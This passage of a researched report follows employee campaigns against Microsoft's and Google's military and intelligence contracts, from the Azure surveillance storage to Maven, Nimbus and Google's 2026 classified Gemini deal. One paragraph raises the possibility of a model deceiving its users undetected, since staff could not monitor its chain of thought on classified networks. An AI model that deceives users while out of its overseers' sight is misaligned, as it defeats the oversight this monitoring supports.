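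Much of what Microsoft sold the Israeli military was general-purpose storage, software, translation and engineers' time. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure* cites an estimate that Microsoft gave intelligence units 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war. The letter also objects that an app for entry permits collects more data about Palestinians than a permit requires.

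A list of the Israeli military's purchases could not show whether it was breaking Microsoft's rules, because a translation service works the same way on a shipping invoice as on an intercepted phone call. The campaign opposed every sale to the military, so it did not need to prove misuse. Microsoft was asking only whether the military had misused what it bought.

### Protests and dismissals

Microsoft first fired members of the group in October 2024, after Abdo Mohamed and Hossam Nasr organised a lunchtime vigil at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, for Palestinians killed in Gaza. The company had not authorised the event and dismissed both men by phone that evening (O'Brien 2024, *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza*). It said it had acted in accordance with "internal policy" (The New Arab, *Microsoft fires employees over vigil for Palestinians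 killed in Gaza*).

Other employees objected more quietly. By February 2025, more than a dozen had asked whether Microsoft was violating its own principles on human rights and harmful uses of AI, according to screenshots described in an AP story in Fortune (2025).

On 4 April 2025 Ibtihal Aboussad, a software engineer, interrupted an executive's speech at Microsoft's 50th anniversary celebration. Microsoft fired her for misconduct "designed to gain notoriety and cause maximum disruption to this highly anticipated event" (O'Brien, 2025). A second protester had already announced her resignation, and Microsoft ordered her to leave five days early. The protest campaign's organisers said in *Meet the fired Microsoft employees challenging the company's complicity* (ScheerPost, 2025) that signatures on their internal petition doubled within weeks and that dozens of colleagues had told them they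 wanted to quit.

In May an engineer, Joe Lopez, shouted at Satya Nadella, the chief executive, during his speech at Microsoft's Build conference, and Microsoft fired him too. In August protesters camped at the headquarters and then occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. Microsoft fired four more employees. It said those who entered Smith's office had seriously breached its code of conduct and the demonstrations on its campus had created safety concerns.

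All of these reasons concern how the employees protested. None of them answers what the employees were saying about Azure.

### The first review

On 15 May 2025 Microsoft acknowledged that it had sold AI and cloud services to Israel's defence ministry during the war. It said it had reviewed these sales because employees and the public had raised concerns about press reports (Microsoft, 2025). The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found "no evidence" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

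Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers or what happens in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. The review therefore covered neither.

The review missed that Israeli intelligence was keeping its recordings on Azure, in Microsoft's own European data centres, and these limits don't explain why. Microsoft does not read what customers store there, so it depended on its business records and on what employees told it. "Those who knew most told the least," according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis by the human rights institute IHRB.

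### The stored phone calls

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli-Palestinian outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a joint investigation into Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources.

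Unit 8200 had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of people it labelled suspects. After its commander met Nadella in late 2021, Microsoft engineers helped the unit build a separate area within Azure, and the unit began storing the calls of millions. One of the project's slogans was "a million calls an hour". Officers could now listen to past calls by people whom nobody had suspected at the time.

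According to the leaked documents, Microsoft was storing 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources also said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. These claims about how the army used the calls rest on anonymous testimony, while documents also support the claims about storage.

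Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. It said Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in May that it supplied the ministry with Azure.

### What Microsoft cut off

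Nine days after the investigation appeared, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions belonging to one unit of the ministry, including some storage and AI services.

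Smith did not go as far as the AP story in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, which said the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers had opened the stored files, because the company treats customers' content as private even in an investigation of this kind.

The ministry remained a customer for Microsoft's software, professional services, Azure and AI services such as translation, and the company kept up its cybersecurity work for Israel. Microsoft's change was small compared with the demand to end every contract. The day after Smith's announcement, Human Rights Watch and five other organisations wrote to Microsoft. They called the decision a positive step and asked the company to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities, according to Human Rights Watch's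 *Palestine* (2025).

The decision may have had little effect on the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands after the newspaper published its investigation, and its sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

### Whether the employees or the journalists caused it

Smith credited the press, thanking The Guardian because its reports drew on people outside Microsoft with information the company could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. Progressive International's *How Microsoft Workers Helped Halt a Major Contract With the Israeli Military* (2025) called the decision a "direct concession" to the staff campaign. An organiser interviewed in The Real News Network's *Microsoft cancels Israeli spy unit access after revolt* credited both journalists and activists, but said cutting off a few services was "by no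 means victory".

The timing suggests that the journalists' investigation influenced Microsoft more than the employee protests did. Employees had protested for about 15 months without getting Microsoft to give up any part of a contract. After the investigation appeared, the company took nine days to order a new review and 50 days to disable the services. The camp and the occupation of Smith's office came after Microsoft had ordered the review, so they cannot have caused it, though they may have affected its outcome.

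The journalists got some of their information from people at Microsoft and from leaked company documents. It is not publicly known whether any of these sources belonged to the campaign or why they talked. The most damaging claims came from Israeli intelligence officers, who described what the recordings contained and how the army used them, which an engineer in Redmond could not have known.

The campaign's clearest contribution came earlier, when it helped bring about the first review. Microsoft stated publicly that this review had found no breach of its terms. When the leaked documents then cast doubt on that finding, the company had to defend it or look again. Without the earlier protests, it might have had no public finding to correct.

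Employees added to the general pressure on Microsoft, which also came from shareholders and human rights groups. *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, published by the Quaker organisation AFSC, distinguishes that pressure from the reporting that prompted the decision. In July 2025, 60 investors had asked Microsoft to examine how it monitored customers who misuse AI. They held $80 million in shares of a company worth more than $3 trillion, so they could embarrass Microsoft but had too few shares to outvote other shareholders.

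Microsoft also had a legal reason to act. Storing the data in Europe exposed it to European regulators, and IHRB describes this as a material risk that alarmed the company. Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022 that European human rights laws might lead to orders restricting such services. That risk might have made Microsoft act even if its staff had said nothing. The reporting was probably necessary, because it supplied evidence of misuse that Microsoft's first review had missed. The employees probably made that evidence harder to ignore, but nobody has published a record of the decision that would distinguish their influence from that of the lawyers.

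### Google and Project Nimbus

Google employees had tried similar tactics a year earlier and won no concessions. They were protesting Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, members of a group called No Tech for Apartheid held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week.

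Google said the employees had disrupted its offices, physically impeded colleagues and stopped them from reaching their workplaces. The organisers said some of those dismissed were only bystanders, but Google replied that it had confirmed every one of them took part in disruptive activity. Some of the dismissed workers filed a complaint of unlawful retaliation with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles disputes over workers' right to organise. Two days after the sit-ins, Sundar Pichai sent staff a memo telling them not to use the company to "debate politics".

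Both companies punished disruptive protest, Google on a larger scale, but this probably doesn't explain the different results. The Google protesters had weaker evidence. Google maintained that Nimbus was not aimed at sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence. Days before the sit-ins, TIME reported on a document showing that Israel's defence ministry was a Google Cloud customer. The document undercut the impression Google had given, but did not show the ministry using the service for anything Google's rules prohibited.

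The contracts also differed. Microsoft sold to the ministry on its standard terms, which ban mass surveillance, so it could disable services by enforcing those terms. In October 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. If so, Google could not have done what Microsoft did without breaching its contract. Google had agreed to those terms before the sit-ins, which suggests that employees would have had the best chance of changing them in 2021.

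| | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence when staff protested | None of a specific breach until August 2025, then leaked documents and intelligence sources | Proof that the defence ministry was a customer, but not of a specific breach |
| Contract | Standard terms that ban mass surveillance | Terms that reportedly prevent the company from suspending service |
| Dismissals | A few people after each protest | About 50 people within about a week |
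| Result | Partial change | No change |

With only two companies and several differences between them, the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most.

### Both companies in 2026

In May 2026 Alon Haimovich, who ran Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left after an internal investigation into its work with the defence ministry. Several governance managers also left, and Microsoft temporarily put its French subsidiary in charge of the Israeli one. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that the central question was whether the Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. This fits IHRB's explanation of why the first review found nothing. EFF, a digital rights group, saw Haimovich's departure as a sign that a company can be held to its own human rights standards,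 "even if incomplete".

Microsoft closed the matter the following month. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that Covington's findings had not changed since September and does not mention the departures. In it, Microsoft promises stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, regular policy reviews as circumstances change, and more guidance for staff.

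Microsoft had also opened a channel called Trusted Technology Review, where employees can report, anonymously if they wish, that the company is breaking its policies on developing or supplying technology. This procedural change addresses the weakness in Microsoft's reporting channels that Shane Jones ran into in 2023. Microsoft has not disclosed how many employees have used the channel or what happened to their reports.

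The campaign has continued. The Arab Daily News' *NO AZURE FOR APARTHEID* (2026) reports that protesters disrupted Build in June 2026, for the third year running. On 1 July, the Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to use their power over the technology they build. In August, a year after the camp in Redmond, organisers still wanted Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

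They may get part of what they want for commercial reasons. According to Globes, the ministry wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mostly for simpler products such as desktop software. It has already moved much of its cloud computing to Amazon and Google. Google, which agreed to classified work for the Pentagon in 2026, therefore seems to have gained Israeli military business as Microsoft lost it.

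## Project Maven and the weapons pledge Google withdrew, 2018–2025

In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees had asked it to cancel the work. Within days Google also promised not to build AI for weapons. Staff pressure clearly influenced the result, and Maven has been the standard example of successful dissent at a technology company ever since. But Google conceded less than the employees asked for, and in February 2025 it removed the weapons promise.

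### The drone contract and the petition

The US military's 1,100 drones collected a vast amount of footage for its analysts to interpret. The Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 to obtain machine learning software that could identify things in these images. Google won a contract that September and worked through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, to conceal its role, which Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the following March (The Intercept, 2018). Google defended the work as "nonoffensive", according to SiliconANGLE (2018). Its software did not fire any weapons, but the military wanted it partly to better target air strikes against Islamic State.

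In April, employees wrote to Sundar Pichai that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and to enforce a public policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology", according to the text in the Software Ethics Casebook. The second request was much broader because it covered every future contract.

*Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (ITPro Today, 2018) reported that more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven and at least a dozen resigned. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees, so fewer than one in twenty signed. Gizmodo (2018) described the departures as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. One employee who resigned said they had become "less and less impressed" with how the company treated people's concerns.

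### Why Google let the contract lapse

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had defended the contract at a companywide meeting, but on 1 June she told her division that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". Three people told Gizmodo that she called the backlash terrible for the company and said Google had taken on Maven when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quoted their account.

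Few of the other cases have such direct evidence of a cause. Greene told her own staff that the backlash was the reason. Her words come second-hand, and "backlash" could include the press and the more than 700 academics who had also asked Google to end the contract. But much of the press coverage was about the employees' revolt, so the effects of the two would be hard to separate.

Google also had a financial reason to continue. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported that executives had played down the deal to uneasy staff as a $9 million contract, while the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. According to VentureBeat (2018), the emails also called Maven "directly related" to a cloud computing contract worth billions. Google's cloud division saw Maven as a way into a much bigger market, so the usual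 explanation that Google gave way because the contract was small is only partly right.

Google could end its work on Project Maven without breaking its contract with the Pentagon, because the contract lasted 18 months. It kept working on the project until the contract ended in March 2019, a slower exit than the cancellation employees had asked for. The terms of Project Nimbus reportedly did not allow Google to withdraw in this way.

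The employees had other advantages in 2018. Experienced AI engineers were scarce, and a dozen resignations might have been the start of a larger loss. Google had encouraged staff to speak out since its early days, and employees had circulated petitions on many subjects, according to a New York Times extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. They had also won before, in 2015, when employees and users got Google to drop a ban on sexually explicit material on Blogger, its blogging service. Nobody has published a record of how Google's leaders weighed these factors, so it is unclear which mattered most.

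### What the 2018 pledge covered

Google published its AI principles that June, with seven general aims and a list of four "AI applications we will not pursue". That list was the closest thing to the policy employees had requested.

| What Google said it would not design or deploy | What the wording left open |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Risky projects whose benefits Google believed "substantially outweigh the risks" |
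| Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | Tools with another main purpose that a military could also use in fighting |
| Surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Surveillance that Google thought acceptable, since it named no norms |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles" of international law and human rights | Products with a lawful purpose that a customer misuses |

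Google also said it would keep working with governments and militaries in many other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It said it would "actively look for" more such work.

The employees had wanted Google to stay out of "warfare technology", a much broader category than weapons. The pledge might not even have ruled out Maven, and Google itself would have decided whether it did. An opponent could argue that software for finding bombing targets directly facilitates injury. Google could reply that the software's principal purpose was to label images, and that people decided what to do with the labels.

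The pledge still had some force. Its second item made no exception for projects whose benefits outweighed their harms, so a manager could not use that argument to defend a project that was plainly a weapon. Employees could also point to the item and ask whether a project broke it.

### The $10 billion cloud contract

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a contract to store and process the Pentagon's data that was worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Greene's division was still pursuing it in June. According to Fortune (2018), Google said it withdrew because it was not certain the work would fit its AI principles and because it objected to the Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier instead of splitting the contract.

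The first reason is plausible, because a company that runs a military's computers cannot easily see what the military does with them. If it was the main reason, the Maven protest had a far larger effect than ending one small contract. But Google may have given up little by withdrawing, because it might well have lost the competition anyway. Amazon and Microsoft dominated government cloud services, and the leaked Maven emails showed that the Pentagon was still "fast-tracking" Google's security clearance.

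Google's conduct a few months later also casts doubt on whether the first reason was decisive. The Intercept (2019) reported that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had told staff in an email that another company would take over the Maven work and use basic Google Cloud computing for some of it. Walker stressed that this was an off-the-shelf service and did not include Google's AI tools. That distinction fit the principles, which said Google would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one. But if Google was willing to rent ordinary computing power for Maven, it is hard to see why its principles would have kept it from renting the same thing to the rest of the Pentagon.

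That July, according to a second report by The Intercept (2019), some employees complained that Google was still helping the Pentagon and the police get advanced AI by giving money and technology to other companies that did the work. Employees had anticipated this in their 2018 letter, writing that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology.

### Fewer places to organise

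Google also made it harder for employees to repeat the Maven campaign, according to Laura Nolan, who had resigned over the project. She told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that after Maven the company "very much started to crack down on internal communication". It closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

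These channels mattered because a petition has to reach people who do not already know its authors. An engineer who can write only to her own team may find 20 colleagues who agree but is unlikely to find 4,000. She also cannot easily learn that another team is working on a military contract.

Laura Nolan had left Google, so she probably relied on former colleagues for some of her account. Google may have had other motives, since it closed its public social network, Google+, in 2019. But her account fits both the rules for internal forums that employees described to Bloomberg in 2023 and Pichai's 2024 memo about politics at work.

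She thought layoffs and cost-cutting had also reduced employees' influence, and that companies now believed AI "may even be able to replace engineers". She said technology workers had never organised very well because their employers had treated them well enough that they hadn't needed to.

### The 2025 revision

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 principles, removing the list of applications it would not pursue. The new version, *Our AI Principles*, does not rule out any particular use. Its three aims are bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and "collaborative progress, together". Google now promises to build products whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", with "appropriate human oversight" and in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

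In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change. They argued that AI had gone from a niche research topic to being as common as mobile phones, and that governments and international bodies had since published shared standards for it. They also wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that "democracies should lead", and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security, among other aims. They did not mention weapons or surveillance.

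Hassabis told Axios that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that capable models were now widely available from many sources (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). In April he told TIME that Google's specialised work for governments would be in areas where the company was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*).

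These are reasonable arguments for working with governments, but they don't explain why Google had to drop the pledge. In 2018 it had explicitly left itself free to work on cybersecurity, and nothing on its list of banned uses would have stopped it from defending people against biological attacks. The availability of other models is a better argument for selling the military a general-purpose chatbot than for lifting a ban on custom-built weapons. Shared standards don't replace the pledge either, since the US framework that Hassabis and Manyika cited, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a voluntary guide to managing risks and does not forbid any use.

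Hassabis told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, although he said that "some countries are building them". He did not make the more direct case for the change, that democracies may need AI weapons to deter countries that build them.

Critics objected to the change and its timing. *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on AI* (2025), an opinion column republished by TechCentral, complained that Hassabis had presented the change as inevitable progress. An AFP report in Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google made the change a few weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Tech.co's *Google Goes Back on Promise to Not Use AI in Weapons* criticised Google for not explaining what "appropriate" oversight meant. It also drew attention to the word "likely" in the promise about benefits, though Google had used the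 same word in 2018.

### Whether the principles had changed

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. By 2025, Google was selling it to the US and Israeli militaries. Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised. Hassabis said he had not, and that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental rule had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that Google still had to respect international law and human rights.

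Hassabis was right that both ideas appear in the 2018 text. But in 2018 Google had applied the balancing rule alongside a short list of things it would not do, and the list was what employees had fought for. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in June 2026 over Google's classified Pentagon contract, made this objection in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Turner wrote that Hassabis had announced the removal of the prohibitions himself, so he could not also claim that nothing had changed. When Turner pointed this out on an internal channel, many colleagues said they were disappointed.

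If a defence ministry asked Google for software to guide an armed drone, a reviewer using the 2018 list could reject the request without estimating its benefits. Under the 2025 principles, the reviewer would have to show that the risks were too great, and a manager who wanted the contract could reply that a more accurate drone would kill fewer civilians.

### How long the change lasted and what it cost

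The pledge stood for about six years and eight months, much longer than most of the concessions in the other cases. Google still did business with armed forces during that time, including the sales to Israel's defence ministry that TIME revealed in 2024. The pledge mainly limited what Google would build specially for militaries, and had much less effect on what they could buy from Google's general catalogue.

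Google seems to have given up little revenue. Its most optimistic internal forecast for Maven was $250 million a year. If sales had reached that level as soon as the first contract ended and stayed there until February 2025, Google would have given up about $1.5 billion over six years, which is a generous upper limit. Even $250 million was less than 0.2% of the $137 billion that Google's parent company took in during 2018.

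Giving up its bid for JEDI ended up costing Google very little, though it looks like a larger sacrifice. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 after a long legal dispute between the bidders. In December 2022 it divided a replacement worth up to $9 billion among four companies, including Google, which had asked for roughly this arrangement in 2018.

By 2025 keeping the pledge meant giving up more potential Pentagon business, because the Pentagon wanted general-purpose AI models and Google had one of the best. In January 2026 Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice president of global affairs, told a staff meeting that the laboratory was "leaning more" into national security work, according to TechSpot. Three months later Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", which can include weapons.

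## Google's classified Pentagon agreement, 2026

On 27 April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 600 employees had asked it to refuse, and several people later resigned. Google kept the contract, although a staff revolt in 2018 had led it to give up Project Maven. Before Google signed, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, a rival AI company, for turning down the same terms.

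### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The dispute grew out of contracts that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Each was worth up to $200 million, and the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described more than 400 pages of paperwork that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies had agreed to exchange information with the military, so their role went well beyond selling it finished software.

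In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. These terms let a government customer use an AI model for anything the law permits, and the company that made the model cannot add its own limits. Companies had 180 days, until 8 July, to accept.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. The company argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to drop the prohibitions. Anthropic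 refused on 26 February.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump also banned Anthropic across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do any business with it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

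Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about the designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked Trump's ban and the order to contractors, but she did not force the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. The government may reject a supplier's terms, as any customer may, but it may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for insisting on them. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats this distinction as the central point of the ruling.

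On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably hear the case. The full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

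A court victory may come too late for Anthropic to win back the Pentagon's business. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon expected in September to have moved all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. The outcome matters more to the next company that wants to refuse the Pentagon. Google had to decide in April, months before either ruling, without knowing whether the courts would protect a company that refused.

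### What Google agreed to

Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. on a Monday, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company confirmed that it had amended an existing contract and would give the Pentagon access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. Google did not publish the terms, and the reported phrase "any lawful government purpose" comes from a single anonymous source who spoke to The Information, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. On 1 May the Pentagon confirmed the deal by naming Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks.

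Under the contract, Google's AI reportedly "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons that lack suitable human control, the two uses Anthropic had prohibited. Legal experts told Fortune's Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. "Should not" expresses what Google hopes for, whereas contracts normally use "shall not" or "may not" to forbid something. This may be why The Next Web described the deal as having no exceptions, while other outlets reported two.

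Google also has no veto over how the government uses its models, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. It must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.

These terms matter most in combination. Suppose a military analyst buys phone location records from a commercial data broker and asks Gemini to list everyone who attended three political protests, with their home addresses. Legal experts told Fortune that US law lets the authorities buy such data and analyse it with AI, even though several statutes and the Fourth Amendment appear to prohibit mass surveillance of citizens. If a safety filter blocked the request, the Pentagon could ask Google to loosen the filter, and Google would have to do so. Google could object that its model "should not" be used this way,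 but would have no right to stop the analyst.

Google would probably never learn of the request. Classified networks are cut off from commercial ones, and Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who led the internal campaign against the deal, guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's own network. Google has not confirmed this. If he is right, the arrangement also creates a safety problem regardless of how the military behaves. One way to catch a model deceiving its users is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google's staff could not read it on a classified network, and the military may not have people trained to do so.

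A DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune worried that these contracts would become normal, and that companies would find it much harder to tighten the terms once their models were more capable. The researcher was less worried about immediate use in weapons, because models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone.

### How the terms compare with OpenAI's

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It said it had protected the same two limits Anthropic had insisted on, though Turner notes that some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

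Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Fortune that OpenAI's contract seemed to give "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. OpenAI's contract also did not appear to require the company to remove safeguards on request. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence as a research professor, judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

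| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic mass surveillance | Prohibited for Americans | Some kinds apparently prohibited | "Should not", with no enforceable duty |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited | Prohibited according to OpenAI, but some analysts see loopholes | "Should not" without appropriate human oversight, with no enforceable duty |
| Safety filters | No duty to loosen them reported | No such duty in the published part | Google must adjust them on request |
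| Evidence | Court opinion | Part of the contract | Leaked terms |

The ranking of OpenAI and Google could change. OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and Bullock warned that the unpublished parts might undermine its assurances. The Intercept has since obtained a contract for OpenAI's classified work, but the government has blacked out much of the document set. In September the outlet was still waiting for the equivalent documents from Google.

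### The campaign inside Google

Turner has written the most detailed account of the opposition. He lost the argument and resigned over it, so he has reason to present the company's leaders unfavourably. Parts of his account have no other public source.

In January 2026, Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people, and Turner initially wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. He concluded that petitions and sit-ins would not work, and that Google would not care much if 100 ordinary engineers left. AI companies depend on a few people whom they would struggle to replace, so he chose one of them, Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. In 2018, Dean and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had both signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

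On 26 February, with Anthropic's deadline a day away, Turner posted a message on DeepMind's internal discussion channel urging Google to "stand strong with Anthropic". He argued that "lawful" was a weak safeguard when the government could interpret the law generously. For example, the Pentagon had said that its killing of more than 150 people off the coast of Venezuela was legal. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. Turner believed that Google disapproved of organising in large channels, so he privately asked the people who had reacted to sign a petition to Dean. He collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research staff within a day or two.

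This got around the restrictions on internal communication that Google had introduced after Maven, but it reached far fewer people than the 2018 petition. Turner had copied Anthropic's position, so his petition sought protection from surveillance only for Americans. He later regretted not asking for more.

#### The brief supporting Anthropic

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in court in March. The nonprofit Protect Democracy organised an amicus brief, which outsiders to a lawsuit file to try to influence the judge. The signatories worked for Anthropic's competitors but argued that its technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Dean signed after Turner approached him. Turner says he was responsible for eight of the 18 signatures from DeepMind.

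Dean was the only Google executive to take a public position in the dispute, according to Turner. The company took no public position. Turner sent Google's lawyers several memos suggesting that the company file its own brief, because the government could otherwise threaten it with the same penalty in every future negotiation. Google did not file one, though Microsoft did.

#### The 25-page proposal

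Turner expected that a general plea to avoid a bad deal would produce a contract that only looked better, so he used his holiday to draft specific terms, with advice from experts in military and surveillance law. His draft prohibited autonomous targeting without human control and the profiling of people who were not under individual suspicion, but allowed uses such as missile defence.

Turner also designed a review body to advise on contracts, and tried to make it acceptable to the people likely to oppose it. Google Cloud would have two of its seven seats, and the body could delay a deal by no more than ten days. Google's leaders could overrule it but would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all AI employees. To abolish it, they would have to give notice and reveal any unresolved breaches. Turner remembered how Google had removed its weapons pledge in 2025 and wanted to make a similar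 change harder to do quietly.

Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and proposed that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April he sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon's deadline was in July and offered to fly to London to answer questions. He never received an evaluation from the senior staff.

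An ordinary bureaucracy might well treat an unsolicited 25-page contract from a research scientist this way, and the policy staff may have had legitimate reasons they could not share. According to Turner, senior managers also told him throughout March that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. If they believed that, they would have seen little urgency in reviewing an alternative.

#### The letter to Pichai

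On the morning of 27 April, Google employees published an open letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified AI work. The Next Web counted more than 560 signatures that day, and the number soon passed 600. Google signed the contract the same afternoon. It had presumably finished negotiating before the letter appeared, so the letter would have come too late to influence the terms.

The letter's signers had asked Google to refuse all classified work. Turner signed it, although his own proposal allowed defensive work on classified networks. He did not think a complete ban was the right limit, but he thought it was better than having none.

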